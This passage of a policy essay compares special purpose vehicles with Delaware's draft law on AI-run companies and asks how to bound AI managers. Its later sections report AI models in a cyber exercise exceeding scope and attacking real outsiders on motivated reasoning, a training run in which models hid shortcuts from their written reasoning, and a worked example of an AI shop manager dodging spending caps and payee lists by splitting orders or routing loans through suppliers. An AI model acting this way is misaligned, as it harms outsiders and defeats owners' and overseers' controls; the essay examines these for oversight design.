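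Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, helped design the vehicles and charged about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors. When the committee criticized Andersen, one of the firm's partners dismissed the report as a "self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's board, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The committee had a reason to protect the board, although it also faulted the directors for poor oversight. The finding about Chewco doesn't depend on the committee's judgment, because Enron and Andersen had already concluded that Chewco failed the 3% test.

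The board had approved Fastow's role in LJM2 despite knowing about the conflict of interest. Notes from a board committee meeting on the first Raptor record that it "does not transfer economic risk". The directors lacked some important facts, including how much Fastow was earning, but they had been told enough to doubt that the hedge was real.

### After Enron

In 2003 FASB replaced the 3% rule with its test of who bears most of a vehicle's risk or receives most of its gains. FASB struggled to define a special purpose vehicle, so it applied the test to a wider class of "variable interest entities", mainly those with too little equity to finance themselves without further support. Under this test, Enron would probably have had to include the Raptors in its accounts, since it supplied most of their assets and stood to lose if they failed.

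The new test was harder to satisfy with a token investor, but it relied on forecasts of gains and losses, which a sponsor could skew in its own favor. In 2010 FASB let some investment funds postpone its next set of rules. IAS Plus reports that the delay was available only if the company applying the rules had no significant "explicit or implicit obligation to fund losses", so an unwritten promise could now affect the accounting.

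In a November filing, Enron (2001) said that it used structured financings "like many other companies". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues instead that Enron's vehicles "hardly conformed to prevailing industry standards" and gave a useful tool a bad name. The Raptors were unlike a car-loan trust, which holds real loans and has outside investors with a lot to lose. But other companies also had a motive to make their accounts look better.

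In *Special Purpose Vehicles* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009), Feng, Gramlich and Gupta summarize their study of 6,473 companies from 1997 to 2004. They estimated how many vehicles each company had in each year, for a total of 22,604 observations. The share of companies with at least one vehicle rose two and a half times over the period.

They then used a statistical model to predict the number of vehicles from each company's characteristics. Companies with more debt and larger bonuses for chief executives tended to have more vehicles, and those with more independent boards tended to have fewer. The model predicted about 1.3 more vehicles for companies in the top quarter for debt than for those in the bottom quarter, and about one fewer for the same comparison on board independence. These are large differences, since more than 70% of the observations had one vehicle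 or none.

They used the model to divide each company's predicted vehicles by likely motive, such as improving the accounts or saving tax. They then compared each group with signs of earnings management, such as reporting a small profit rather than a small loss. One more vehicle predicted by accounting motives was associated with an 18% higher probability of that outcome. They found no similar link for vehicles with economic or tax motives.

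This is suggestive, but the researchers could not observe why a company created a particular vehicle. They inferred the motive from characteristics such as debt, which might also lead a company to manipulate its earnings in other ways. The vehicles could be a symptom of financial pressure rather than a means of relieving it.

Banks appear to have noticed the same distinction. *The Use of Special Purpose Vehicles and Bank Loan Contracting* (Kim, Song and Wang, 2014) applied the same measure of vehicle use to 11,088 bank loans made between 1997 and 2008. Companies with vehicles generally paid higher interest and faced more demands for collateral and more restrictive covenants. But vehicles that seemed to serve an economic purpose were associated with better terms. A bank can ask a borrower for private information about its vehicles, which most small shareholders can't do.

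### Many small companies, one large one

The charter of a special purpose vehicle restricts the vehicle, not its sponsor. The car lender can rescue its trust, send it bad loans or set up another trust, and the first trust's purpose clause does not govern any of these actions. Restricting the sponsor takes a separate contract or law, enforced by someone who can inspect both the sponsor and the vehicle.

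A group of vehicles can also do together what no single vehicle is allowed to do. Suppose a law limits each AI-run company to $5 million of consumer credit. The agents running the garden-furniture company could set up ten more companies, each with a narrow charter, its own bank account and $4 million of loans. Each company would comply with the limit, but the agents would be running a $40 million lender. They could also divide the work by function, so that one company buys loans, another borrows the money and a third collects the instalments. An auditor who checked the companies one at a time might find nothing wrong.

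One remedy is to apply the limit to all companies under common control, but ownership records alone may not identify them. Chewco's formal owners were two people with $125,000 at stake, and a record of their ownership would not have shown how much the company depended on Enron. AI-run companies might also have unrelated owners and still take instructions from the same agents. An auditor would need to find out who can change those instructions and who pays when one of the companies loses money.

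## Legal proposals for companies managed by AI

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, runs daily operations and hires employees (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Luna also posts monthly updates on the shop's blog, so some of the public reporting on the experiment comes from the AI being tested.

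Delaware officials want to create a legal form for companies with AI managers, called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Their decision matters beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create the AIC and a temporary program for testing it. Nobody had introduced the bill by November 19, according to Quinn. A state representative who worked on the proposal told the news outlet Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

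The draft brings back the purpose clause, which ordinary company law has mostly abandoned, but leaves out many of the other limits placed on a special purpose vehicle.

### Getting into the test

The program is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which the state waives some rules for a few firms and observes the results. Applicants must be companies or other entities organized in Delaware. They describe the product or service they want to test, the risks to customers and bystanders, their plan for winding down, and the Delaware rules they want waived. They must also swear that they can switch off the AI agent.

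A committee with ten voting members decides on each application, normally within 30 days. The members include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state supreme court. If another state agency enforces a rule that the applicant wants waived, that agency can refuse the waiver, and the committee must accept its decision. Nobody can get an exemption from criminal or consumer-protection law, and people harmed by the test can still sue for damages.

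A successful applicant forms an AIC and becomes its only *member*, or owner. An AI agent must manage the company. If the AIC loses its agent, the member runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another. A court may dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an agent. An owner who loses confidence in AI management therefore can't take over permanently and would have to find a different AI or close the company.

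An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. Taken literally, this would keep Andon Market out of the sandbox, since shops sell to people. The garden-furniture company could sell to hotels but not to households. The drafters may not have intended such a strict limit, because the AIC must also tell counterparties how to complain about consumer-protection violations. If they did, it would be one of the strongest protections in the bill.

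Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that the state does not endorse the product, and when the test will end. Each test can last up to 24 months. The program closes 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law.

### A purpose clause the owner can rewrite

An AIC's public charter, called a certificate of formation, must contain a statement of purpose, which the draft defines as "a reasonably detailed description of the nature, purpose, and scope of the business". The AIC has the power to do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to carry on its business within that statement.

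An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company". When the reporter asked whether that included a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but added that he didn't think a company would really do it.

A detailed statement of purpose can still be broad. An owner could file ten pages describing five different businesses, much as companies did when courts treated acts outside the charter as void. Even so, a detailed statement would improve on "any lawful act". If the garden-furniture company's statement covered only selling outdoor furniture and letting its customers pay in instalments, buying consumer loans from other lenders would clearly breach it.

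But the owner may amend the statement at any time. If the owner of the furniture company learned in March about the consumer loans, it could file an amendment adding consumer lending, and from then on the loans would be within the company's purpose. A special purpose vehicle usually needs its lender's consent for such a change. A lender to an AIC could negotiate for the same right in its loan contract, but the draft doesn't require the lender's consent. The owner or its agent must sign the amendment, and the draft doesn't expressly prevent the owner from using the AI as that agent.

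Amendments at least leave a dated public record, unlike silent drift into a new business. A customer or journalist could see when a furniture seller became a lender.

The sandbox adds a second limit that the owner can't change alone. Officials may suspend an AIC for going beyond either its stated purpose or its approved application, and the owner needs a separate application for each product it wants to test. The furniture company could therefore amend its charter to allow consumer lending and still be suspended from the program for making loans. This limit is the closest thing in the draft to a lender's power to block amendments, but it is in the temporary half of the bill. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said she wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent state law if the test goes well. Owners could then change their companies' purposes freely unless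 legislators kept some version of the second limit.

The operating agreement, a private document that governs the owner's relations with the company, cannot change the purpose stated in the company's public certificate. This prevents an owner from publicly filing a narrow purpose and privately giving the AI a broader one. But the certificate may contain only six items, including the company's name, its owner's name and its purpose. A limit on debt, which a special purpose vehicle would have in its charter, would so have to go into the operating agreement or a loan contract, where other creditors might never see it.

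The draft could also bring back some of the unfairness of *ultra vires*. It treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings, and it grants the company powers only within its purpose. Unlike Delaware's corporation law, it has no section that keeps a contract valid when the company lacked the power to make it. If a warehouse rented space to the furniture company for a forbidden sideline in car parts and then asked for its rent, the company might argue that it had no power to sign the lease and that the warehouse should have known. A judge might reject that argument, since the draft doesn't declare such contracts void and offers other remedies. One more sentence in the draft could remove the doubt, and the statement of purpose could be added to what an AIC must disclose before it does business.

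### The AIC beside a special purpose vehicle

The main differences are these:

| Feature | Typical special purpose vehicle | AIC under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One building or one pool of assets | Any lawful business except banking, described in reasonable detail |
| Changing the purpose | Needs the lender's consent until the debt is repaid | Owner may do it at any time, but the approved application still limits the test |
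| Capital | Set by the deal | Minimum set by the secretary of state, which the owner must maintain |
| Debt | Usually the main loan or notes and limited ordinary bills | No specific limit |
| Separateness | A dozen or so covenants | A separate entity by law, but no list of covenants |
| Outside veto | Independent director, for bankruptcy | None over the company's decisions |
| Monitor | Trustee, rating agency and lenders | State officials, with creditors able to go to court |
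| Records | Servicer's reports and company accounts | A signed record of every action by the AI manager or the owner |
| Sanction | Default, and often a claim on the owner's guarantee | Suspension, dissolution and possible liability for the owner |
| Owner's bankruptcy | Designed to leave the vehicle running | Dissolves the AIC |
| End date | Usually when the debt is repaid | Test ends within 24 months, though the AIC itself has no fixed end date |

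Lenders want a special purpose vehicle to survive the bankruptcy of the firm that set it up. Under the draft, by contrast, an owner that goes bankrupt stops being a member, an AIC without a member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change that. Federal bankruptcy law often overrides terms that take property from a debtor because it filed for bankruptcy, so a court might not apply this rule as written. The rule makes sense if the aim is to ensure that every AI-run company has a solvent owner. But it would be a poor fit for an AIC that provided an essential service, since customers could lose the service if its owner went bankrupt.

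The draft is much looser on separateness than a typical loan agreement. An AIC's failure to follow formalities does not by itself make its owner liable for its debts. Many states treat ordinary limited liability companies the same way, because small businesses often neglect their paperwork. In place of that paperwork, the draft requires both the AI manager and the owner to document every action in a signed record. If they comply, an investigator could learn much more about an AIC than about most small companies. But an AIC could keep perfect records and still move money back and forth between its account and its owner's.

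Nobody outside the company can veto what it does. An owner could try to add a veto to the operating agreement, which the AI manager must obey, for example by requiring an independent director's consent to a new line of business. But the agreement cannot change the section that puts the AI in charge, so a court would have to decide whether this requirement only guides the AI's management or unlawfully takes part of it away.

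### How far the owner is protected

The draft starts from the usual rule that a company's owner isn't liable for its debts. It goes further than ordinary law by also protecting the owner from claims that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. To meet that standard, the company must, among other things, be able to pay its debts as they fall due, have enough capital for its business, and hold at least the minimum cash set by the secretary of state. An auditor could check the cash from a bank statement, but would need judgment to decide how much capital is enough for the business.

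Even if the AIC has enough capital, its owner is liable if the owner used it for fraud or a willful violation of law, or "caused or allowed" business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. Willful violations include those where the owner should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

The draft's exception for business outside the purpose is its most direct borrowing from special purpose vehicles, where breaching a covenant can make the owner liable for a nonrecourse loan. The exception gives the owner a reason to notice when the company strays from its purpose. Because the test is what the owner should have known, ignoring the company would not be safe. The owner has a right to see every record, so a court might expect it to have noticed that half the company's money was going into consumer loans. It's less clear how much an owner should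 learn from an AI that logs 10,000 decisions a day. Careful owners would probably pay for a second system to read the log, or define the purpose so broadly that no one needs to read it.

The draft also doesn't make clear how much the owner would owe. If the furniture company has $2 million of unpaid debts, including $3,000 from a forbidden experiment with barbecues, the owner might be liable for only the $3,000 or for the full $2 million. The *Cherryland* litigation showed how expensive such loose wording can be. The AIC must also reimburse its owner for many legal liabilities that come with ownership, unless the owner broke its duty of care. An owner might argue that it had been careful and that the company should cover the penalty.

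A larger uncertainty concerns capital. The owner must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors may enforce that duty. Suppose the official minimum is $250,000 and the furniture company has $300,000 in cash, no debts and no insurance. A batch of its parasols collapses at a hotel, and injured guests win $2 million. To be adequately capitalized again, the company would need more than $2.25 million in assets to cover both the debt and the minimum. The owner would therefore have to add about $1.95 million, which would allow the guests to collect in full.

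But the draft also states that ownership alone does not make the owner liable for the company's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". If a court gave that sentence priority over the conflicting section, the guests would get $300,000, which is $1.7 million less than under the other reading. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC's shield is like that of "any limited liability company", which suggests that he expects the guests to get the lower amount.

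The owner of an AIC in the sandbox will always be another entity. The developer who guaranteed the Cherryland mortgage had personal wealth at stake, whereas an AIC's parent could be a limited liability company with little money. The parent must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not require it to keep that capital afterward. The committee could make this a condition. Without it, a parent could pay its money out to its own shareholders, and the penalty for drift and the duty to add capital would have little effect.

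### Who would notice

The secretary of state or someone the secretary chooses would run the sandbox. This administrator could demand records, and the AIC's owner would have to submit periodic reports and promptly disclose anything that goes wrong. Under the draft, "record" covers everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output, which is far more than the trustee of a car-loan trust sees.

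The administrator can immediately suspend the AIC and order it dissolved if she has reasonable grounds to believe that it is acting outside its purpose or is about to. The owner may appeal to the committee, but the committee's decision is final and no court can review it. By contrast, the lenders to General Growth and Kingston Square had to persuade a judge, and they failed in both cases.

The draft would also let a creditor or the attorney general ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for exceeding its purpose, though the court could choose a milder remedy. Delaware's corporation law gives creditors no such right. A creditor that lent money to a furniture seller, for example, would have good reason to object if the seller became a consumer lender. But the draft gives creditors no right to see the company's records, so they would need to negotiate for access or learn about the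 change some other way.

Other parts of the enforcement scheme would be weaker. The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the owner may sue in the AIC's name. If the owner drained the company, no one else could sue on the AIC's behalf unless a receiver or bankruptcy trustee took over. The log could also disappear before the last claims arrive, because the owner must keep records for at least two years after its time in the sandbox ends, while some people with claims against a dissolved AIC have three years from the published notice to sue.

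The draft also doesn't require anyone independent to hold the log or compare it with bank records. The administrator could demand both. But if her office received only the company's own reports, it would be in much the same position as Tricolor's lenders.

The secretary of state would chair the committee that admits companies, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital, and be the first to hear about problems. She has also publicly promoted the AIC, and at a June meeting she said that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. This conflict of interest resembles that of a rating agency paid by the firms it rates. The test itself would raise little money, since a hundred AICs paying $1,000 a year each would bring in $100,000 a year. The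 conflict would matter most at the end of the test, when officials had to decide whether it had gone well enough to make the new form permanent.

### A company with no people in it

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for about a decade that existing law on limited liability companies (LLCs) lets software control an LLC that has no human members. In the best-known version of his argument, a person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides. The person then resigns as a member. The company now has no owner, but it still exists and can own property and sign contracts.

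LLC laws commonly dissolve a company that has been without members for some period, often 90 days. Bayern answers this objection by arguing that these laws leave a great deal to the operating agreement, which might provide for the company to continue. Alternatively, two companies could own each other. A court might reject either arrangement because legislators almost certainly did not have it in mind, but they did not clearly forbid it.

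John Nay and his co-authors similarly argued in a 2023 *Science* essay that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company without a human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall the essay in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). Nay now runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the AIC.

If Bayern is right, companies without people could exist even if a state refused to pass a bill like Delaware's, but in a form that imposes no capital rule, log or statement of purpose. The draft closes both of his routes for AICs, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member, whatever its operating agreement says, and one AIC may not be a member of another. An AIC's owner may name a human representative to act for it, and the company's registered agent must have that person's contact details.

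The ban covers only direct ownership, so an AIC could own an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. During the test, the committee would see both applications and could refuse the second. It would also be better placed than a company's own auditor to spot a dozen small AICs with related owners or the same AI agent. If anyone could later form an AIC by filing a certificate, somebody else would have to look for such chains.

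The draft doesn't change ordinary LLC law, so someone who wanted to avoid the draft's capital requirement and log could still try Bayern's method, or own an LLC in the usual way and let an AI make the decisions.

### The critics and the replies

Most public criticism concerns the shield for owners, but the critics disagree about whether it is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the protection its designers intend. He also asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

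The draft gives some support to both professors' doubts. The duty to keep adding capital could make the shield weaker than an ordinary LLC's, so owners may have little reason to volunteer for it. The draft also gives owners stronger protection than usual against claims that the AIC was their agent, even if they chose the AI, trained it and set its goals. Owners could still be sued for their own conduct, presumably including deploying an agent they knew to be faulty. But the injured hotel guests would have to prove what the owner did wrong, and the evidence would be inside the owner's systems.

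Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies would fail and push the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give the AI a legal identity, so that its conduct is visible and there is a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee behind the proposal, said in June that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when those agents' transactions went wrong.

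This is partly persuasive, because the draft presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that the company knows whatever its agent knows. A victim therefore wouldn't have to prove what happened inside the software. But having a defined company to sue helps only if that company has money. An ordinary company that uses AI can already be sued, and the people behind it may be too. The AIC improves on that mainly if the secretary of state sets the minimum capital high enough for the risks of each business, and the draft includes no figure or formula for that minimum.

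The threat that companies will move offshore is also weaker for some businesses than for others. A firm that trades digital currency could move easily, but a furniture seller with a warehouse in Delaware and customers who want to be able to sue it probably could not. And a company that wanted to escape supervision would probably not apply for a program that requires a log of everything it does.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, began an investigation on October 26. The committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, cited a "potential for harm" and a "lack of transparency". According to TechSpot, Comer asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI programs. The governor's office was reviewing Comer's letter in late October.

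Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez publicly describe Norm Ai as leading the partnership, which at least partly answers Comer's question about the industry's role. In June, Spotlight Delaware found no clear sign that a large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. But it reported that in April the investor Mark Cuban had called for a state to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, and that Meyer had replied "On it!"

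His complaint about transparency is stronger. Records that companies submit to the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. Some secrecy is reasonable, because applicants have to reveal their plans and weaknesses. But the exemption would also cover the application that sets the second limit on what an AIC may do. A supplier who wanted to know whether the furniture company may make consumer loans could read the statement of purpose but not the application.

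Legislators might have to decide whether to keep AICs before they see the program's results, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that its expiry will leave them "a full record for deciding how to legislate". Under the draft, the program may start as late as six months after the bill becomes law. If it starts that late, it would close 30 months later, on about the day the act expires. The committee would have up to six months after the last test to publish its final report. It may issue interim reports but doesn't have to.

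## Does the template carry over? The argument premise by premise

The case for bounding AI-run organizations in the way that lenders bound special purpose vehicles needs six premises:

1. Somebody can write the organization's purpose so that a stranger can tell what falls outside it.
2. Someone other than the manager can see acts outside the purpose.
3. That person has a reason to look and the power to act.
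4. A breach has a consequence that the organization cannot undo.
5. Those whom the limits bind cannot change them.
6. The work worth giving to an AI fits inside such limits.

A company could satisfy five of these and still escape its bounds by failing the sixth. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding for a given company, the chance that all six held would be only 53%.

### What a stranger can tell

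Drafters already know how to write a clear purpose clause, such as one that limits a company to owning one named warehouse. They can test the wording in advance by describing 100 possible acts to two people unfamiliar with the company and asking which ones the clause forbids. If the two disagree about 20 of the acts, the clause needs more work.

But precise wording leaves gaps, and a capable AI may be good at finding them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises this objection to a proposal that developers build AI agents to obey the law. An agent that follows only the letter of a rule may take the nearest alternative that the wording allows. To follow the spirit, it has to work out what the rule is for, which takes the kind of value judgment that the proposal's supporters hoped to avoid.

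Suppose a shop may buy and sell bicycles but may not lend money. It buys a bicycle for $5,000 from another company belonging to the shop's owner, and sells it back three months later for $5,100. The two trades are permitted, but in substance they are a loan at about 8% a year. A list of approved suppliers would stop this, as long as the owner's other company wasn't on it. A list of permitted activities generally leaves fewer gaps than a list of prohibited ones, but it also blocks good ideas that nobody thought of when writing it.

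There is also evidence that an AI manager shouldn't judge what its own purpose covers. In July 2026, some AI models in a cybersecurity exercise acted against real people who had nothing to do with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the exercise and reports that this caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026). According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

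Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why this happened in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The model often stated, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated and therefore part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid reasons, all of which favored the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning". An AI shop manager that reasoned this way could persuade itself that almost any profitable sideline was "convenient" for selling bicycles.

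### Is an AI manager's log evidence?

An AI-run company can keep much fuller records than a human manager would. But a "log" may contain three kinds of record, which deserve different amounts of trust:

| Record | Who produces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, deliveries and copies of sent messages | Banks, carriers and mail providers, if the company sets it up that way | Shows what happened but not why |
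| Reasoning written during the work | The AI | May omit or misdescribe the real reason |
| Answers to an auditor's questions | The AI | May not match what the AI does |

An accident at Google showed the weakness of written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the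 drop in the first run. That run was small, and Google did not release a model from it.

Suppose an AI manager takes 100 shortcuts a month and mentions 89 of them in its log. If its behavior then changed as much as the Google model's did, it would take 126 shortcuts and mention 80. An auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, even though hidden shortcuts had risen from 11 to 46.

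An owner who retrains an AI manager whenever its log contains something bad may end up with a cleaner log but worse conduct. It is probably safer to use the log to decide what to investigate, and to freeze payments or call in an auditor based on what the bank and suppliers report.

Questioning the manager doesn't solve the problem either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation with seven models. Six often went ahead with the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. An auditor who asks an AI manager whether it would ever lend money to an affiliate may get the right answer but learn little about what the manager will do.

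Still, the researchers describe access to the models' reasoning as "crucial" for understanding the incident, even though they had no clear way to verify that reasoning. A mention of a forbidden loan in a log is a good reason to look for the loan, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that there was none. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. A shop's closest equivalent is an unexpected payee on a bank statement.

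### Who would read it

Full records are of little use until somebody searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January. The company noticed the missing set in August while preparing records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

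Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million, and Anthropic's Claude model reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. AI can therefore check far more records than people could read. But the January case had been in Anthropic's own files for about seven months, and it came to light because an outsider was about to see those files.

For an AI-run company, the best candidate to check for a breach is someone who would lose money from it. A lender has reason to look for new debts, and a liability insurer, which would have to pay injured customers, has reason to check whether the shop fits brakes properly. Neither would care much if the shop misled a supplier, and the owner might even benefit. Checking for that kind of conduct takes either a public supervisor or a reviewer whose job doesn't depend on the owner's approval.

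The need for this checking may shrink as models improve. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of its runs, but newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but its behavior is harder to interpret because it usually stated that the results it saw were fake.

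The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test. All of the scenarios involved cybersecurity, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often an AI would cheat a supplier.

### What a manager that owns nothing can lose

A human manager who breaks the rules may lose a salary, a career or their freedom, but an AI manager has none of these to lose. If a court fines the company, the owner loses the money.

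*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that liability can influence an AI anyway. It proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Whatever goals the AI managers have, they will need money, energy and computing power to pursue them, and the company holds all three. A fine reduces what the managers have to work with, so they have reason to avoid it even if they don't care about the law. In the long run, companies whose AIs squander resources will also fail, and those whose AIs manage resources carefully will remain.

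This argument works best for an AI with lasting goals that depend on one particular company. A manager whose only goal is to raise this quarter's sales has no use for next year's assets. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the models they studied were mainly aiming to complete the task at hand, though their evidence is indirect. Competition between companies may not help much either, because it also favors companies that break rules without getting caught.

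The company's small size also limits how well fines can deter it. Suppose a lie to a supplier earns a shop $1,200 and has a 3% chance of discovery. A $10,000 fine would cost the shop an average of $300 per lie, so lying would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $40,000 to make lying unprofitable. The shop has $100,000 of capital and cannot pay a larger fine, so no fine on the company could deter this lie if the chance of discovery were below 1.2%.

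Punishment can also work by taking away the ability to act, whatever the manager wants. If the bank closes the shop's account, the AI can't pay anyone. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which hold their own assets and answer to a regulator that must approve them first, even though they are not legal persons. For an AI, equivalent sanctions might include taking fines from a reserved computing budget or revoking its permission to use computing power.

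Such a sanction is permanent for the company, but the owner could start another company the next day with the same AI. To prevent that, the authorities would have to record which owner and which model ran the old one. Holding the owner liable would also help, since the owner chooses the AI and certainly has something to lose, which may not be true of the AI.

### Keeping the limits out of reach

An AI manager can't amend a list that only the bank can edit. Such limits are much stronger than instructions to the AI, however firmly worded. In one replay of the AISI incident, the researchers added a section to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work that told it not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials. A more prominent instruction might have worked better, but a rule that fails one time in eight is a poor substitute for a bank that refuses the payment. In the wider tests,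 some of the models that held back mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm they might do. AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Owners can get around limits too. General Growth replaced its vehicles' independent managers just before filing for bankruptcy, and Gorton and Souleles found signs that investors expected sponsors to rescue their vehicles despite the rules. If a shop's small capital is meant to keep it small, an owner can undo that limit by adding money. The charter should therefore require outside consent for new capital as well as for new activities.

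The manager can also change while the charter stays the same. A developer may replace a model overnight with a more capable version, which may find gaps in the charter's wording that the old one missed. Hernandez Delgado suggests that major retraining or a jump in ability should require new approval, much as a fund needs approval to change its strategy.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, raises the more far-reaching objection that AI agents may increasingly help to write and enforce the rules that apply to them. They can already draft legislation and judicial opinions and interpret contracts. They could begin to shape their own rules in a small way long before they make laws. For example, the shop's AI could draft an amendment, the reviewer's AI could summarize it, and the reviewer could approve it after reading one paragraph. A human would formally have made the decision without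 anyone having read the amendment itself.

Waiting periods would help a little, because they give a second person time to object. It would help more if approval required two parties with different interests, such as a bank and an insurer, and if neither relied on a summary from the company asking for the change.

### A bicycle shop with $100,000

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a bicycle shop and appoints an AI to manage it. The shop spends $40,000 on stock and keeps $60,000 in the bank. It employs two people to serve customers and assemble bicycles. Its limits fit on one page:

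| Limit | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy new bicycles, parts and accessories, and sell them to the public for payment at the time of sale. Do nothing else except what running the shop strictly requires. |
| Permitted payees | The bank pays only the names on its list: eight suppliers, the landlord, the insurer, the power company, the payroll firm, the AI provider, the reviewer and the tax office. Refunds go back to the customer's card. |
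| Spending caps | $5,000 per payment and $15,000 per week. No borrowing, and no credit to customers. Suppliers have agreed that an order above $5,000 doesn't bind the shop until the reviewer signs it. |
| Outside veto | A reviewer at an accounting firm must approve new payees, larger payments, new capital, dividends, a different AI model and any change to this page. No answer means no. The owner must give the bank 30 days' notice before replacing the firm. |
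| Records | The bank sends its statements, and suppliers send copies of their invoices, directly to the reviewer. A mail provider keeps every message for seven years, and the AI cannot delete any. |
| Wind-down trigger | If the bank balance stays below $25,000 for five business days, or the reviewer finds three breaches in a year, the bank stops all payments except wages, rent, taxes and refunds. The reviewer's firm then sells the stock, pays the creditors and returns the rest to the owner. |

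First, a supplier offers the AI $30,000 worth of bicycles for $24,000, and the AI places the order. The supplier notices that the order needs the reviewer's signature, so the shop owes nothing yet. The reviewer might well approve it, since buying bicycles is the shop's purpose, but the offer could expire while she decides.

The AI could instead place five orders of $4,800 each. None would need a signature, and the weekly cap would only spread the payments over two weeks. The reviewer would see five similar invoices within days, but only after the shop had committed to the purchases. If the bicycles sold for half what they cost, the shop would lose $12,000. A monthly cap on orders from each supplier would prevent this.

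Next, the AI tries to lend $5,000 to the owner's café, which is short of cash. The payment fails at once because the café isn't on the bank's list. To get around the list, the AI would need a supplier's help, perhaps by overpaying for helmets by $4,500 and having the supplier pass the extra money to the café. The reviewer could find the overpayment at the end of the month, but only if she compared the helmet price with earlier invoices and didn't just check the totals.

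Now suppose the city council is considering requiring every AI-run shop to have a human manager on duty. The AI tries to pay a lobbyist $2,500, and the bank refuses this payment too. If the AI asks to add the lobbyist to the list as a "marketing consultant", the reviewer can ask for the contract.

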